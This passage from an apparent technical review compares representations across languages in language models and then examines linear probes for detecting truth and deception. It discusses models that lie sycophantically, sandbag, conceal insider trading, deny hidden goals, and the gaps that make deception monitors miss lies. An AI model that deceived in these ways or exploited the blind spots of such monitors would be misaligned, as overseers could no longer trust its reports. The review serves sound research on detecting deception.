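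| Sentence represented by | PWCCA | CKA or SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Falls | Rises |
| Average of all tokens | Rises, but less clearly | Rises |

Similarity fell only when they combined PWCCA with the summary token. To test how much information the summary token holds about a sentence, they used it to search for each English sentence's translation among 10,000 sentences in another language. In the early layers, the closest summary token almost never belonged to the right translation. It was right more often in later layers, but averaging all the tokens was more accurate by about 0.3. BERT's training uses the summary token only at the last layer, so training does little to make earlier layers store a sentence's meaning there. The high similarity that Singh and colleagues found near the input may therefore have had little to do with meaning.

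Del and Fishel used CKA on averaged token representations to compare 378 pairs of languages, and found that most pairs were similar in the middle layers. Hindi and Urdu were clear exceptions, so the model was not language-agnostic for all of its languages.

However, CKA and CCA both ignore rotations that can make a classifier trained on English fail on French, so neither measures what transfer requires. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) reports that CKA correlated at over 0.9 with the accuracy of matching sentences to their translations, and explains that both scores are unaffected by rotation.

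Other measures compare each neuron's activity in one language with the same neuron's activity in another, so rotating one language's representations can change the score. Del and Fishel introduced one such measure, average neuron-wise correlation, in 2022. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) tested it alongside CKA, SVCCA and a new neuron-based measure. The new measure correlated most strongly with both task performance and transfer, though its designers also ran the comparison.

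### Separate models with a CKA of 0.76

Two models can have a high CKA even if they share no weights and neither was trained on the other's language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained on text in a single language. The study used nine models with 125 million parameters each, which gave 36 pairs of languages. The models have the same architecture but different vocabularies, weights and training texts. At most 0.1 per cent of the lines in the non-English training texts were in English.

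The researchers ran translated sentences through each pair of models and computed linear CKA at the last layer. They then shuffled the sentences on one side and computed CKA again. The last column of the table rescales each score so that the shuffled value becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

| What they compared | CKA, translations | CKA, shuffled | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens in a sentence | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
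| Average that gives later tokens more weight | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Individual words and their translations | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The middle row suits these models best because a token's activation can only reflect the text before it, and later tokens have more text before them.

Sentences match about twice as well as words, even after rescaling. Averaging over a sentence removes much of the detail about each word and leaves properties such as the topic. The last layer is also used to predict the next word, which often differs between translations. After "red" in "the red house", an English model has to predict "house", while a French model has already read *maison* when it reaches *rouge*. The 0.36 for words is therefore better evidence about individual concepts than the 0.76 for sentences.

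The sentence scores are far above chance, but the shuffle was unrestricted, so some of the match could come from topic and length.

The result doesn't depend on the Goldfish design. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five monolingual models with about a billion parameters each, built by different groups, and found an average CKA of 0.71 for translations and 0.18 after shuffling. Within the Goldfish family, CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. It was also higher for related languages, at 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

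### Rotating one model onto another

CKA measures how similarly two sets of activations are arranged, but it doesn't provide a map from one to the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried to fit a map between each pair of models. They used about 5,000 translated sentences per pair, fitting the map on 80 per cent of them and testing it on the rest. For each test sentence, they mapped its activation into the other model's space and checked whether the nearest activation there belonged to the correct translation.

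| Map | Correct translation is nearest | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.71 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.71 |
| Any linear map, plus a shift | 81.4% | 0.76 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.76 |

The first two rows have the same CKA, but without the rotation, a sentence is almost never closest to its translation. The lower rows have a higher CKA but match fewer sentences. The researchers suggest that a rotation preserves the angles between activations, while the more flexible maps distort them to reduce the average error.

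The researchers then tested whether a model could use an activation from a different model. They gave the German model a prompt such as "Die Hauptstadt von Japan ist" (the capital of Japan is) and replaced its activations on "Japan" with the English model's activations on "France", rotated into the German model's space. They did this at every layer from a chosen one to the last, and counted it as a success if "Paris" became more probable.

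The rotated English activations succeeded for 85 per cent of the country pairs. Activations for "France" from the German model succeeded for 98 per cent, which is the ceiling. Random activations with the same average and spread succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations less than half. From a baseline of 50 per cent, the rotation gained 35 of the 48 points available, or 73 per cent of the possible improvement. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated activations succeeded for 66 to 85 per cent of pairs, with ceilings of 76 to 98 per cent.

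This is stronger evidence than CKA, especially since the researchers fitted the rotation on whole sentences and did not adjust it for the new task. But they describe the intervention as flipping the model's prediction, and the score doesn't show that because it counts any increase in the probability of "Paris", even from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

A better control would be a rotated activation for a third country, such as Egypt. Replacing "Japan" with any other country might make "Tokyo" less likely and every other capital more likely, so the true chance level could be above 50 per cent. The researchers also picked the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. When they fixed the layer in advance, the rotation still did better than the random control on all seven kinds of fact they tested between English and German, although three of the sets were too small to be conclusive.

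### What a high CKA means inside one model

The Goldfish models share no components, so representations of two languages can have a CKA of 0.76 without sharing any. A single multilingual model with the same score might use the same features for English and French, or it might have separate parts for each language, like the first invented model.

Claims about shared circuits have the same ambiguity. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) compared how models handle grammar in English and Chinese and found evidence that they use the same circuit. But some of the models were monolingual, and across separate models "the same circuit" can only mean the same design, while the causal claim is about the same components.

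Matching sentences without a rotation is a simple test for shared directions. With the separate models, it was right only 0.2 per cent of the time. Del and Fishel also used no rotation with multilingual BERT, and matching by averaged activations identified the right sentence out of 10,000 at least 30 per cent of the time in later layers. This suggests that BERT's languages share directions, although their shared vocabulary makes matching easier when a name or numeral appears in both sentences. A researcher could repeat the test on sentences without names or numerals, with separate monolingual models as the baseline.

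### Translations in the training data

If separate models can reach similar arrangements, a model may not need translated sentences in its training data to align its languages. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested this by training four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model.

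They first compared translations by cosine similarity, which was high in the middle layers of every model. But random pairs of English and Finnish sentences followed the same pattern, because the models' activations all lay in a small region of the space. Translations still scored higher than random pairs, but this gap alone does not show shared meaning, since it also appeared in an untrained model. Names and other tokens that occur in both languages could have caused it.

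PWCCA gave a clearer result, rising to about 0.7 in the middle layers of all four models. This was well above the scores for the untrained model and for shuffled sentences, and the amount of parallel data made no visible difference. Leino and Tiedemann averaged over tokens, so their results fit the earlier finding that PWCCA fell in BERT only when researchers used the summary token.

The researchers also measured how well each neuron's activity could identify the language of a sentence. In every model, about 38 per cent of neurons were close to useless for this. A neuron that responds to commas would fall into this group, just as a comma feature would qualify under the entropy score. The model without parallel data had 3,448 neurons that identified English fairly well, while the other three had between 3,165 and 3,208. This could be a small effect of parallel data, but the number didn't keep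 falling as the amount of parallel data increased, and there was only one model for each amount.

In a final test, the researchers added a vector to the activations to make the models continue English stories in Finnish. All four models wrote fluent Finnish that was at least loosely related to the story. Early in training, the model with 5 per cent parallel data wrote more coherent continuations than the others, but most of that advantage later disappeared.

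The study covers one pair of languages, and the ordinary web text may have contained translations that the filters missed. Within those limits, it suggests that parallel data may speed up alignment between the languages but has little effect on how aligned they are once the model is fully trained.

### Do models think in English?

A model could share concepts across languages and still favour one language. Most training text is in English, so some researchers have proposed that models translate a French or Chinese prompt into English internally, work out the answer, and translate it back.

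Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for signs of concepts shared between languages in Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They used the logit lens. A model normally turns only its final activation into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

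In one task, which doesn't involve English, the model translates the French word *fleur* into Chinese (花). During the first half of the layers, the lens showed neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent. "Flower" then became the most likely token, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern was similar in all three sizes of Llama 2 and when the models had to fill in a missing word.

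The lens could give this result even for an activation with nothing English in it, so the result doesn't establish that the model represents the English word first. Suppose an activation contains only the concept of a flower, with a strength of 10. The output step scores each token by multiplying the activation by that token's vector. If the vector for "flower" has a component of 0.3 along the concept's direction and the vector for 花 has a component of 0.1, the scores are 3 and 1. Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so "flower" gets e², or about 7.4, times the probability of 花.

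Wendler and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They measured how closely the activations lined up with the vectors of output tokens, relative to how closely those vectors lined up with one another. In the largest model, this measure was only about 20 per cent until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30 per cent. The lens therefore missed much of the activation in the middle layers. They conclude that the model works with concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages.

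Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend a stronger position. They applied the lens to whole sentences from four newer models and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, whose written words can't be mistaken for English ones, the proportion was 0.71 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.69 for Mixtral 8x22B, 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.41 for Aya 23 35B, which had the most multilingual training of the four. The words that appeared in English first were mostly nouns and verbs, and in Llama and Aya, words such as "the" and "of" rarely did. It would be useful to also count how often the German or French equivalent of a Mandarin word appears, since a shared concept might make several translations more likely at once.

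Schut and colleagues' second argument comes from steering. They built vectors for topics such as "animal" from sentences in five languages, added them to the model's activations, and checked whether the next sentence contained the word in the output language. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. They argue that if the space of concepts were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

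That doesn't necessarily follow. The models were trained on far more English, so they may represent the topic of an English sentence more accurately, which would make the English vector a less noisy estimate of a shared direction. An English vector that makes a model write about animals in French is good evidence for the direction claim. The vectors from different languages also had fairly high cosine similarities, although each had a part specific to its language.

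The same study contains further evidence of sharing. The researchers took a model's activations for "the capital of Canada" in two languages and mixed them in different proportions. If each activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, any mixture contains the same Ottawa part:

α(Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − α)(Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + α·Dutch + (1 − α)·English

The models' accuracy on the mixtures generally stayed between their accuracies in the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer. The models tended to answer in English, which is equally consistent with a bias toward English at the output and with reasoning in English.

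### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

Interventions on individual features can separate the content of a computation from its language. Lindsey and colleagues ran three such experiments on the "opposite of small" prompts, including the synonym swap described earlier. In each, they changed one part of the computation and checked whether the other two stayed the same.

| Part replaced | Where they replaced it | Result |
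|---|---|---|
| Operation: "antonym" by "synonym" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Word: "small" by "hot" | Early layers, on the word itself | An antonym of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language: one language by another | First few layers, last token | The antonym of "small", in the new language |

Like the synonym features, the "hot" features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese. The study's text gives a strength only for the operation, the six times normal activation mentioned earlier. The synonym features began to take effect at about the same strength in each language, so the later layers probably respond to them in much the same way in all three.

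Swapping in the reverse direction would also help test whether the operation is fully shared. If it is, synonym features from a French prompt should work in English at about the same strength. If English has a special role, they might need to be stronger.

The features also show that similar directions don't prove similar functions. Intervening on the "antonym" and "synonym" features had opposite effects on the answer, but the vectors that the dictionary uses to detect them all had positive dot products with one another. Some similarity is to be expected, because both groups of features respond to a request for a related word. Cosine similarity alone could therefore suggest that they share a concept.

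These experiments cover only a few prompts, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Harrasse and colleagues provide some independent support from other models, where they could change the output language by intervening on a small set of frequently active language features in the final layers.

### Where the positions agree

Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate view of the debate about English. The features for the operation and the word are multilingual, but English has an advantage when the model chooses its output, and they describe it as the default. The multilingual features for saying "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depended more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular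 language. English quotation marks also suppressed features that hold back the English answer and promote foreign ones.

A model like this could produce nearly all the results in the debate. The logit lens would show English words in the middle layers, because shared concepts have stronger connections to English tokens. English steering vectors would work in French, and the same features would be active for a text and its translations. The logit lens is therefore evidence that English is closer to the output, and feature overlap and swaps are evidence that the content is shared.

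The remaining disagreement is about whether the model needs English to reach an answer in another language. Sharing can arise without English, as in the model that Harrasse and colleagues trained on four other languages, but a model trained mostly on English might still rely on it. To test this, a researcher could remove the English-specific part of the middle layers' activations while the model answers French questions. If this harmed the answers much more than removing the German-specific part did, that would support the view that the model needs English.

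The table lists the main claims from this debate, with the measure that bears most directly on each one.

| Claim | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Languages arrange sentences in a similar pattern | CKA against shuffled sentences | Supported, even for separate models |
| Languages arrange individual words in a similar pattern | CKA on translated words | Supported, but the match is much weaker |
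| Translations lie close together without a rotation | Finding the nearest sentence | False for separate models; partly true for multilingual BERT |
| Translations activate the same features | Overlap fraction against unrelated paragraphs | Partly true, mostly in the middle layers |
| The same features can drive the answer in several languages | Swapping features | Supported for a few prompts, at high strength for the operation |
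| Middle layers are closer to English words than to others | Logit lens | Supported for several models, mainly for nouns and verbs |
| Models must pass through English to answer in other languages | Logit lens and English steering vectors | Not established, since shared concepts could give the same results |
| Parallel training data increases sharing | PWCCA, neuron counts and steering | Little lasting effect for English and Finnish, at up to 5 per cent of the data |

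## Case: truth and deception

A lie detector that works everywhere would need the model to represent truth along the same direction in every context. Since 2023, researchers have reported both that such a direction exists and that it doesn't. They disagree partly because "truth" covers three properties: whether a statement in the prompt is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, and whether the model is asserting something it represents as false. A model that gives a wrong date by mistake is incorrect but isn't lying, and a probe that detects errors may miss lies.

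### Negated sentences and the choice of layer

In early work described by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations from true and false statements about several subjects, and the classifiers could also judge statements about a new subject. Marks and Tegmark then found that linear probes were enough and transferred between some datasets. Garg later showed that wording alone can't explain this transfer. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested similar classifiers on negated sentences, accuracy fell by roughly 20 per cent.

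A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" may learn whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the sentence is true. It would then classify "Paris is not in Australia" as false, even though the sentence is true.

Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that two directions are involved. The average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones is g + q for affirmative sentences and g − q for negated ones. Here g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose sign flips when the sentence contains "not". A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative sentences has the weights g + q. If g and q are at right angles, the gap between its average scores for true and false negated sentences is

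(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

The probe transfers if g is longer than q, gives reversed predictions if q is longer, and does no better than guessing if they are equally long.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and g for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers g accounted for more. Probe transfer followed the same pattern. Probes trained on affirmative sentences were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers.

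At layer 7, the model represents truth in opposite ways in the two kinds of sentence, but at layer 25 it represents truth along a shared direction. A researcher who studied only one of these layers would reach a conclusion that is correct for that layer but not for the other.

Even at layer 25, probes could fail on harder statements. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, where a native probe reached 0.82. It kept about 22 per cent of the native probe's gain over guessing. Poulis and colleagues suggest that two-city statements need no real counting, because the model can check each city directly.

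The truth direction also depended on the prompt. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a direction nearly at right angles to the one found without the question. But asking for an evaluation also helped some probes transfer. Those trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 with one.

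### Seven sets of questions

Azizian and colleagues tested whether probes can detect when a model's own answers are correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths word problems. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B for each dataset, then tested it on the other six. Probes for three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's data, but those for biology and maths transferred poorly. Two other models gave similar results.

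The researchers call most pairs of probes "near-orthogonal", meaning their cosine similarity is below 0.5. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59, so cosine similarity explained about 35 per cent of the variation in transfer.

A probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a native probe. But a probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than the native probes, so a single set of weights could work for every task it was trained on.

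Adding the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. That doesn't follow, because overlapping directions reinforce each other when their cosine is positive.

In another, more convincing test, they looked for the best probe for each task among all weighted sums of the other six probes, and it did worse than a native probe. Part of each task's best direction therefore can't be built from the other probes, though the tasks could still share the rest.

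### A cosine of 0.3

A cosine of 0.3 would be near-orthogonal by this definition, but it is far above chance. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions they average 1/d. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction therefore also averages 1/d, which gives

typical size of a chance cosine ≈ 1/√d

The probes for Qwen had 3,584 weights, so chance cosines are typically about 0.017. A cosine of 0.3 is 18 times as large.

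This comparison can exaggerate the evidence. If the activations, and the probes trained on them, occupied only about 100 dimensions, the typical chance cosine would be 0.1, and 0.3 would be only three times as large. Two probes may also be similar for reasons unrelated to truth. A stricter baseline is the cosine between a truth probe and probes for unrelated properties of the same prompts.

Even a cosine far above chance can mean poor detection. Suppose activations vary equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1 among true statements and among false ones, and the two groups differ only along one direction. A probe with cosine c to that direction sees only a fraction c of the gap between them. If the scores follow bell curves, its AUROC is:

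| Cosine with the best direction | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same cosine of 0.3 gives an AUROC of 0.66 or 0.80, depending on how far apart the groups are.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that the conflicting findings are compatible. They built datasets of true and false statements for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built two datasets of lies.

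For sycophantic lies, they first asked Llama 3.3 70B science and maths questions without any pressure. They then repeated the questions with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer, and counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree. The control for each lie used the same question and expert, but the expert preferred the model's original answer.

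In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so true statements are labelled as lies. This labelling is debatable, but it separates literal truth from what the user expects.

Native probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 on every dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes also worked on most of the existing deception tests, which include insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

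Reversing that last probe would give 0.72, so it seems to have partly learned literal truth, with the opposite sign. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied such reversals in a simple game. A model is given a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell allies that number and rivals the other one. In conversations with allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that always deceived rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

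When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 on conversations with rivals, so the truth could still be decoded from the model's activations. However, this second probe also had more training examples, and the prompt stated the secret number, so the probe may have detected information copied from the prompt.

Ying and colleagues had similar success with a joint probe trained on all their datasets, which did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. One direction can therefore separate honest from dishonest examples in every context they tested. It can't track literal truth alone, because literal truth has the opposite relation to honesty in the expectation-inverted dataset. It might track whether the model is being honest, or add up separate signals for different kinds of lie.

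This result is compatible with that of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes also did well on tasks they were trained on and poorly on a task left out. Success on every training context doesn't show that a probe will detect a new kind of lie, and Ying and colleagues warn that broadly trained detectors may still miss new kinds.

### A cosine weighted by the data

Plain cosines explained only 56 per cent of the variation in transfer in this study (R² = 0.56), and many were close to zero even for pairs that transferred well. The model's activations have 8,192 numbers but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Plain cosine weights every dimension equally, including thousands that hardly affect any probe's scores because the activations barely vary along them.

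Ying and colleagues used the covariance-weighted cosine, also called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test context, which describes how much the activations vary along each direction. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It is 1 if both probes rank the examples in the same order with proportional gaps between scores, and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

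Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with variances 100 and 1. The plain cosine between probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.80. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first number.

| Weights of the two probes | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.83 |
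| (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1) | 0.83 | −0.80 |

In the second row, the weights look similar but the scores mostly disagree.

The weighted cosine between a transferred probe and a native probe explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 56 per cent. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, found that the weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.93 across three models, several layers and 24 datasets. The plain cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06.

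The follow-up also explains why the relation is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If there are equally many true and false statements and the scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. When the native probe separates the groups almost perfectly,

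weighted cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

With s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45. With s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Over most of the range, the AUROC is close to 0.5 + 0.56 × the weighted cosine. By this rule, the AUROC of 0.55 on sycophantic lies corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.09, and the reversed AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to about −0.39.

This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. If a native probe is almost perfect, its scores nearly match the labels. The weighted cosine is then nearly the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels, which also measures how well that probe works. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples from the new context to train the native probe, and those same examples are enough to compute the transferred probe's AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is therefore more useful for explaining transfer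 than for predicting it before any labels exist.

The relation also weakens in some conditions. R² fell to 0.79 when the native probe was a mean-difference probe, and to 0.84 in simulations where some datasets had very unequal numbers of true and false statements.

### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all contexts to those that work in only one. To find them, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few directions also worked in every context.

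They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets and trained probes on each dataset separately. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth and retrained probes on the rest. The new probes still worked in their own context and transferred to some, but not all, of the others, so some directions appear to be shared by only some contexts.

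This explains how the studies could reach opposite conclusions. A probe trained on one dataset mixes general and specific directions, and how well it works on other datasets depends on how much of each it contains. But a direction that works on only one dataset may reflect a quirk of that dataset, such as how its false statements were written, rather than a special kind of truth. The evidence for the general directions is stronger because a quirk is less likely to recur in every context.

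To test whether Llama 3.1 8B uses these directions, the researchers added them to its activations on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much this changed the difference between the log-probability of the right answer and that of a wrong one. Specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.05. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by 0.93.

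Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output. The steering results are weak evidence for this. The effects are small, and a test made up of factual questions favours directions learned from factual statements. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the odds even more than the general one did. Later layers also do seem to respond to the general direction, since it reduced the odds rather than leaving them unchanged. As with the function and concept vectors in the previous experiments on "antonym", the direction that works in the most contexts may not be the one that produces the answer.

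### The effect of further training

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, can change how much two contexts share. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. AUROC was 0.74 for both Llama 70B and 8B before post-training, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the chat versions. It also fell in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly.

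The paper suggests this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show which change caused the other, or whether some other effect of post-training caused both.

Not all further training does this. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction in Qwen3-32B and tested it, unchanged, in 15 models, including versions fine-tuned on false information about the world. AUROC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. The test used only plain true and false statements, so it doesn't show whether a probe for sycophantic lies would transfer as well.

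### Attempts to make probes generalise

Several 2026 studies tried to build probes that work on new kinds of lie without labelled examples of them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using the same facts but different pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest. The choice of pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

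| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is biased upward because the researchers picked each pair by its score on the test data. Native probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so even the best pairs missed much of the available signal.

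Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing lies and tested them on reports that concealed insider trading. A language model selected the principal components that seemed to represent a general contrast, and restricting the probe to these raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. On sandbagging, the same method raised AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662. Selecting components using labels from the new context gave 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. The training data therefore contains directions that transfer, but they are hard to identify without examples from the new context.

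Cleaner labels can also help. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. This meant the answer's length and style could not predict the label. Non-linear probes trained on TriviaQA scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset, close to their 0.69 to 0.76 on new TriviaQA questions, so their modest scores on the second dataset reflect a weak signal more than poor transfer. On a third dataset, about obscure topics, they scored only 0.57 to 0.68.

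Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, asked models to play honest and deceptive characters and used the differences between them to define a few directions. Probes limited to these directions transferred better between most datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, extended the method to larger models. In Llama 3.3 70B, their persona direction had an average transfer AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. It also did better than ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma models, but worse in Qwen 2.5 72B, where it scored 0.453 and they scored 0.559.

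### The same denial, true or false

Al Zami and colleagues also show that an AUROC of 0.5 can be a misleading chance level for a single direction. In one of their datasets, a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. Nearly all the lies are versions of "I do not know", while most honest answers claim knowledge. Many directions separate wordings this different, and 2.5 per cent of random directions had an AUROC above 0.926. The persona direction's AUROC of 0.912 was therefore within the range of chance.

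A related direction, built from characters who deny knowledge, flagged 88 per cent of the lies but also 95 per cent of the honest denials. On replies with exactly the same words, the main persona direction scored 0.72, and random directions reached 0.73.

They then built another direction using questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. On identical replies, this direction scored 0.79 in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral, above the range of random directions. It was only just above that range in Qwen and within it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Several models may therefore contain a signal that they can answer the question, but it differs from the persona signal that transferred best overall.

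A larger and more varied training set may capture both kinds of signal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, mostly falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and tokens. They tested it on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one had. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the honest denials.

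This is the strongest evidence so far that a detector can generalise to a new kind of lie, since the replies alone could not reveal which model was lying. It is weaker evidence for one shared truth direction, because a flexible probe can combine many directions. The probe might also respond to signs that the model has the goal, even when the model isn't lying about it.

### Choosing a probe for deployment

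The evidence supports some meanings of a "shared" truth representation much better than others, and each has different consequences for a monitor.

| Meaning of "shared" | Evidence | Consequence for a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Every context contains a readable signal | Strong for the datasets tested, weaker for hard statements | Labelled examples from a new context will often produce a good native probe |
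| A probe from one context works in all others | False | A high score on factual statements says little about sycophantic lies |
| One direction works in every context used for training | Supported by joint probes | Train on every kind of lie that matters, including cases where honesty and literal truth differ |
| A joint probe works on new kinds of lie | Mixed, with the best results from large and varied training sets | Leave whole kinds of lie out of training and test on those |
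| General and specific directions coexist | Supported, though some specific ones may be quirks of a dataset | Consider a specialised probe for each serious threat alongside a general one |
| The model relies on the general direction to be truthful | Not established | Use the direction for monitoring, and don't assume that changing it will make the model honest |

A monitor also needs few false alarms, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. The truth direction in *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of true statements, it caught only half of the false ones. If 20 of 10,000 statements were false, a monitor with these rates would catch 10 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

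Lies are even harder to detect. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of each dataset's honest answers, and none caught half of the lies in any model. One of their probes had an AUROC of 0.936 on the false denials of knowledge, but it caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set on ordinary conversations. A team should therefore measure how many lies its probe catches at the threshold it will use, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the layer or the system prompt.

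## Setting a threshold and wording the claim

Researchers need a threshold that suits their purpose, whether they are setting up a monitor or claiming that two contexts share a concept. They can't simply copy one from another study, because the same score can mean different things in different models.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) demonstrated this with six text encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector. Search tools and similar systems often treat two sentences as a match when the cosine between their vectors reaches a fixed value. Tacheny applied a cosine threshold of 0.8 to 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, 24.5 per cent of the pairs had a human rating of at least 0.8.

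| Encoder | Pairs accepted at 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people rated at least 0.8 | The same after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
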